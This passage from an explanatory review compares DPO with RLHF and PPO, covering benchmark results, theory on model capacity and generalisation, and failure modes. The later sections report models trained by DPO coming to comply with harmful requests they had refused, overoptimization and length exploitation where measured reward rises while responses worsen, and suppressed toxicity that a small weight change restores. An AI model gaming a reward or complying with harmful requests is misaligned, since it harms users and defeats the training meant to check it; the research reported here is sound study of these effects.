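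Iterative training is not always worth the trouble, either. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) gave both versions of DPO the same initial preference data, labeled by a "golden" reward model that also judged the results. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average win rate was 63.3% for offline DPO and 72.7% for iterative DPO. But iterative DPO overtook offline DPO only in its third and last round, and it took 2.7 hours instead of 0.9. When they flipped 45% of the labels, offline DPO won by 37.6% to 11.3%, because iterative DPO had trained its reward model on nearly random labels and then used that model to label all its new pairs. This is an extreme case; with 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO was still ahead by 54.4% to 49.1%.

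The same experiment suggests that newly generated responses explain only part of iterative DPO's advantage. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate preference model on the original pairs, then trained DPO on that model's estimated probabilities as well as the plain labels. This raised the win rate to 68.0%, closing half the gap to iterative DPO without any new responses.

### Results in DPO's favour

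*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) placed DPO above PPO, the reverse of the 2024 studies. It compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Reddit summarization and Anthropic's dialogue data, both of which the 2023 DPO paper also used. The best methods included DPO, IPO, GRPO, best-of-N training and REINFORCE, a much older and simpler relative of PPO, but not PPO itself.

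But this was online DPO, which collected new preferences during training, so the result supports the DPO loss and not the offline method. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter model that was right about 70% of the time, and some models earned high rewards by repeating the same output. Spangher and colleagues tuned three settings per algorithm, and those they list for PPO do not include batch size, which had made a large difference in Xu and colleagues' code experiments.

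*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports scores for PPO itself. On a chat benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 6.45 with DPO, 6.36 with GRPO and 6.23 with PPO, while SmolLM-3B scored 4.94 with PPO and 4.70 with DPO. The base models scored 6.33 and 4.84, so none of the training changed much, and the similar scores are weak evidence that the methods are equally effective.

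The same problem affects part of a larger study. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in about 240 controlled runs. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO solved 58.0% of the test problems, SFT 54.4% and offline DPO only 49.1%. At 0.5 billion, DPO was slightly ahead of GRPO, 34.0% to 32.5%, with a small fraction of the computation. On the harder MATH benchmark, five 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with different methods, including the GRPO and DPO models, scored within 0.6 points of each other, and Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. That is plausible, but no method changed the model's scores on general reasoning tests by more than 0.3 points, so there was hardly any improvement to compare. The study has no online results for the 3- and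 7-billion-parameter models, where DPO might have ranked differently.

Li also tested 19 modified versions of the DPO loss against the original, with five runs each. None was reliably better after correction for the number of tests. One of them, SimPO, was clearly worse, yet it came first among the offline methods at 7 billion parameters. A better offline loss may exist, but a good result at one model size is weak evidence for it.

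Other recent work favours offline DPO because it takes little compute and trains stably. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which describes a language model for statistics, reports that several GRPO configurations often shifted performance from one benchmark to another instead of raising it. Switching to DPO produced the project's most balanced model. This result is relevant to small teams with little time for tuning, but it does not show what well-tuned GRPO would have achieved.

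Cost matters even more when training agents that search the web. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, found that 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees alone, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They instead trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent with SFT and offline DPO, using 21,000 pairs of search sessions. It scored 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, a test of difficult web searches in Chinese, compared with 25.5 for WebSailor-32B, a larger agent trained with online reinforcement learning. WebExplorer-8B, an online-trained agent of the same size, scored 31.8 on that test but scored lower than the offline agent on three of the other five tests.

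These agents had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the algorithm. Most of OffSeeker's score came from SFT, which reached 24.2 before DPO added 2.4 points. On the same test, reinforcement learning raised the score of a later 30-billion-parameter WebSailor from 28.3 to 44.1, but lowered another agent's score, DeepDive-9B's, from 15.7 to 15.1.

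## Why do the two methods differ in practice, and what can go wrong in DPO training?

DPO and RLHF can differ even with unlimited, error-free preference data, because a language model can't represent every policy. With limited data, they also generalise differently from the same pairs. DPO training can make the preferred responses less likely, and in one experiment this led models to comply with harmful requests they had previously refused.

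### When one of the models is too simple

Gopalan and colleagues constructed a small example in which DPO makes a policy worse. A prompt has three possible responses, numbered 1 to 3, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number, t, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1. Training starts at t = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising t makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, so no change in t can make both more likely. Nearly all the preference pairs compare responses 1 and 3.

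The true rewards of responses 1 and 3 differ by 1, so the DPO loss on these pairs is lowest when the difference between their implicit rewards, βt, is also 1. With β at 2, DPO sets t to about 0.5, which lowers the probability of the best response. RLHF with the true rewards moves t in the opposite direction.

| | t | Response 1 (reward 2) | Response 2 (reward 3) | Response 3 (reward 1) | Mean reward |
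|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.88 |
| RLHF | −0.33 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 2.13 |

DPO fails in this example because the data is lopsided. If all three kinds of pair were equally common, DPO would also move t in the right direction. The example also assumes that RLHF's reward model learns the value of response 2 from the few pairs that include it. That assumption is safe only with a very large dataset.

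Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which gives every training response an extra adjustable number so that the policy alone doesn't have to account for the whole reward difference. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly before preference training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The experiment had no RLHF model, so it doesn't show how much of PPO's lead over DPO comes from the problem AuxDPO addresses.

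A reward model can also be too simple, and then DPO has the advantage. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which method would do better with unlimited data:

- If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the optimum, RLHF still finds the best available policy, while DPO may miss it.
- If the policy can represent the optimum but the reward model can't represent the true reward, DPO finds the optimum, while RLHF may miss it because it maximises the wrong reward.
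- If both are too simple, either method can win. They tie when the policy's implicit rewards and the reward model cover exactly the same set of rewards.

Shi and colleagues checked the first two cases with GPT-2-large, using online DPO. RLHF did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they trained only the last layers of the reward model.

Shi and colleagues expect a policy to be weaker than a reward model of the same size. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but a policy chooses one token at a time, so its probabilities must reflect how good the possible continuations are after each token. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with Meta's finding that online DPO performed about as well as GRPO. Their own proof shows that fresh responses may not help DPO at all when the policy is too simple.

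Shi and colleagues also attribute DPO's 2023 lead over PPO on sentiment control to a weak reward model, but DPO beat PPO even when PPO used the true reward.

### Learning from a limited number of pairs

RLHF may also need fewer preference pairs than DPO. Shi and colleagues prove this for a simple task with two-token responses, where the reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features. With n pairs, the squared error of a separate reward model can shrink to about k log d / n, while the error of DPO's implicit reward stays at about d/n or more. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. DPO loses the benefit of the simple reward because the policy's probability for the first token must also reflect the rewards of likely second tokens, which can depend on all the other features.

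The proof doesn't establish that a practical reward model would beat DPO. The faster rate requires a search for the best small set of features, which takes too much computation when there are many features. A method fast enough to use has a guaranteed error of about √(k log d / n). The lower bound for DPO applies only once n is around d² or more, and at that size the fast method's guarantee is weaker than d/n. However, in a test with GPT-2-large and 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, separate reward models learned more from small datasets than DPO's implicit reward did.

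*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same solution under idealised conditions, including a policy and a reward model that can represent the same rewards. Yet in its experiments training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points in win rate, whether training used all the preference data or only part of it. This is puzzling because the reward model that labelled new responses for online DPO had learned from the same pairs as offline DPO and had started from the same SFT model. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from, so its labels should have added nothing.

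Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn to judge from relatively few pairs, and online training only has to search among policies that are optimal for a simple reward. If this is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested that in two ways:

- They had the models write two-word summaries, which need almost no planning. Online training added only about 1 point.
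- They scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a summary written by a person. Judging by this standard requires knowing that summary, and a model that knows it could simply copy it. Online training added nothing.

They also nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, which barely raised the win rate, so a larger number of samples is an unlikely explanation. The two main tests support their hypothesis, although a two-word summary also leaves less room for any method to improve.

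Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the related idea that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the model must also learn to generate good responses. They trained Pythia-1B on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, yet the language model could not produce a single valid route. A model can evidently learn an accurate implicit reward without learning to generate good responses. A task that is hard to generate for therefore doesn't necessarily put DPO's reward at a disadvantage, though this doesn't explain away the summarization results.

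Razin and colleagues instead trace the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on exact wording. An implicit reward is a sum over the specific tokens in a response, so training that raises it for one response may leave it unchanged or lower it for a paraphrase. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which can be similar for two responses with the same meaning. In tests on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models did better on paraphrased and translated responses. Implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code.

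Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that DPO's implicit reward model generalizes less well than a separately trained one. On data like the training data, neither was better overall, with the separate model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other data, the separate model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

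In one test, they switched from Reddit posts to CNN and Daily Mail articles, as Rafailov and colleagues had done in 2023. The implicit reward again did worse, even though DPO's summaries of such articles had beaten PPO's. Accuracy at ranking summaries therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a model writes them. Ranking accuracy does matter when the reward is used to label new training data. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with iterative DPO on Gemma-2B, labels from a separate reward model raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 10.1% to 13.9%, while labels from the implicit reward raised it only to 11.1%.

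### Responses missing from the data

A preference dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and the DPO loss depends directly only on the responses in that dataset. Xu and colleagues argue that DPO can therefore go wrong in more ways than PPO. According to their Theorem 4.1, any policy that PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss, but PPO cannot reach every policy that minimises the DPO loss.

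DPO can reach solutions that PPO cannot, as an example with three responses proves. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset has one pair, in which response 1 beats response 2. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever response 2 has zero probability and response 1 does not, so DPO could end up with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9. PPO could not end up there, because the RLHF optimum multiplies each reference probability by some factor, which leaves response 3 at zero.

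However, language models compute probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every response a probability above zero. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and β is 0.1. The policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 is now also the RLHF optimum for a reward model that fits the pair perfectly and scores response 3 higher than response 1 by 0.29. Nothing in the data rules out that difference. If the reward model can represent any reward, PPO can therefore reach every solution that DPO can, and the strict separation disappears. This agrees with the equivalence that Swamy and colleagues prove.

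The methods can still differ in which of these solutions they tend to reach. PPO samples responses that are not in the dataset, so the KL penalty can hold their probabilities down, whereas offline DPO never samples them. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this in an experiment with small networks, using eight prompts and eight responses. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23, while the KL penalty kept PPO from making the same mistake.

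Raheja and Pochhi's survey of preference training, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), describes a related theorem by Yuda Song and others. To guarantee the best policy, offline methods such as DPO need data that cover whatever any candidate policy might write, while online reinforcement learning only needs data that cover what the best policy would write. Swamy and colleagues accept that this difference contributes to the gap, but they doubt that it explains all of it, because adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO does not fully close the gap.

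### Likelihood displacement

DPO can also lower the probability of the preferred responses. In the worked pair from the first section, the reference model gave the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. If training moves these to −44 and −48, the log-ratios are −4 and −10, and with β at 0.1 the margin is −0.4 − (−1.0) = 0.6. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.437, but the preferred response is now about 55 times less likely than under the reference model. Log-probabilities of −39 and −43 would give the same loss while making the preferred response more likely than under the reference model.

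Whether a fall of this kind is a mistake depends on which responses gain the probability that the preferred one loses. The RLHF optimum also lowers the probability of a preferred response if other responses have much higher rewards.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement, and show that the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning. When they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. The update pushes the model towards "No" and away from "Never", but the two words have similar internal representations, so much of the push cancels out. What remains can raise the probability of an unrelated or opposite word.

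The same thing happened when DPO was used to train models to refuse harmful requests. Two models that already refused most such requests each wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled refusals as better. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on new prompts. This happened even though each model was trained on its own responses.

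Razin and colleagues devised a similarity score, based on the model's internal representations, that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss, much as Meta did for Llama 3, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. They think displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, where DPO has a good record. The danger is greatest when both responses in a pair are nearly identical and a different kind of response would be harmful.

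### Certain preferences, overoptimization and length

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair of responses, which makes every preference look certain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, certainty implies an infinite difference in reward, so the DPO loss keeps falling as that difference grows, whatever the value of β. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis by Fisch and others in which DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity in magnitude, often leaving even preferred responses with almost no probability. An ordinary reward model is trained with the same loss, so RLHF can also produce infinite rewards.

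IPO addresses this problem by giving the margin a finite target. Raheja and Pochhi write its loss as (margin − 1)², which rises again once the margin passes 1. With β at 0.1, the log-ratios differ by 10 at the target. IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues also observed with this loss.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still overoptimize, meaning that further training improves the measured reward but makes the responses worse. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a slight decline late in their dialogue training was an example. A 2024 follow-up by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found overoptimization in DPO. Quality first rises and then falls as the policy moves further from the reference model, as in RLHF.

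Response length is one feature that training can exploit. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO can greatly exaggerate a modest preference in the data for longer answers. SimPO addresses this by using the average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, as its reward, so that a response's score doesn't grow simply because it has more tokens. It also drops the reference model and requires the preferred response to win by a set margin. Li's mixed results for SimPO suggest that these changes do not help reliably.

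DPO can also suppress an unwanted ability without removing it. In the 2024 paper *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues studied how DPO made GPT-2 less toxic. The parts of the network that promote toxic text were still there after training, but the model had learned to bypass them, and the researchers could make it toxic again with a small change to its weights.
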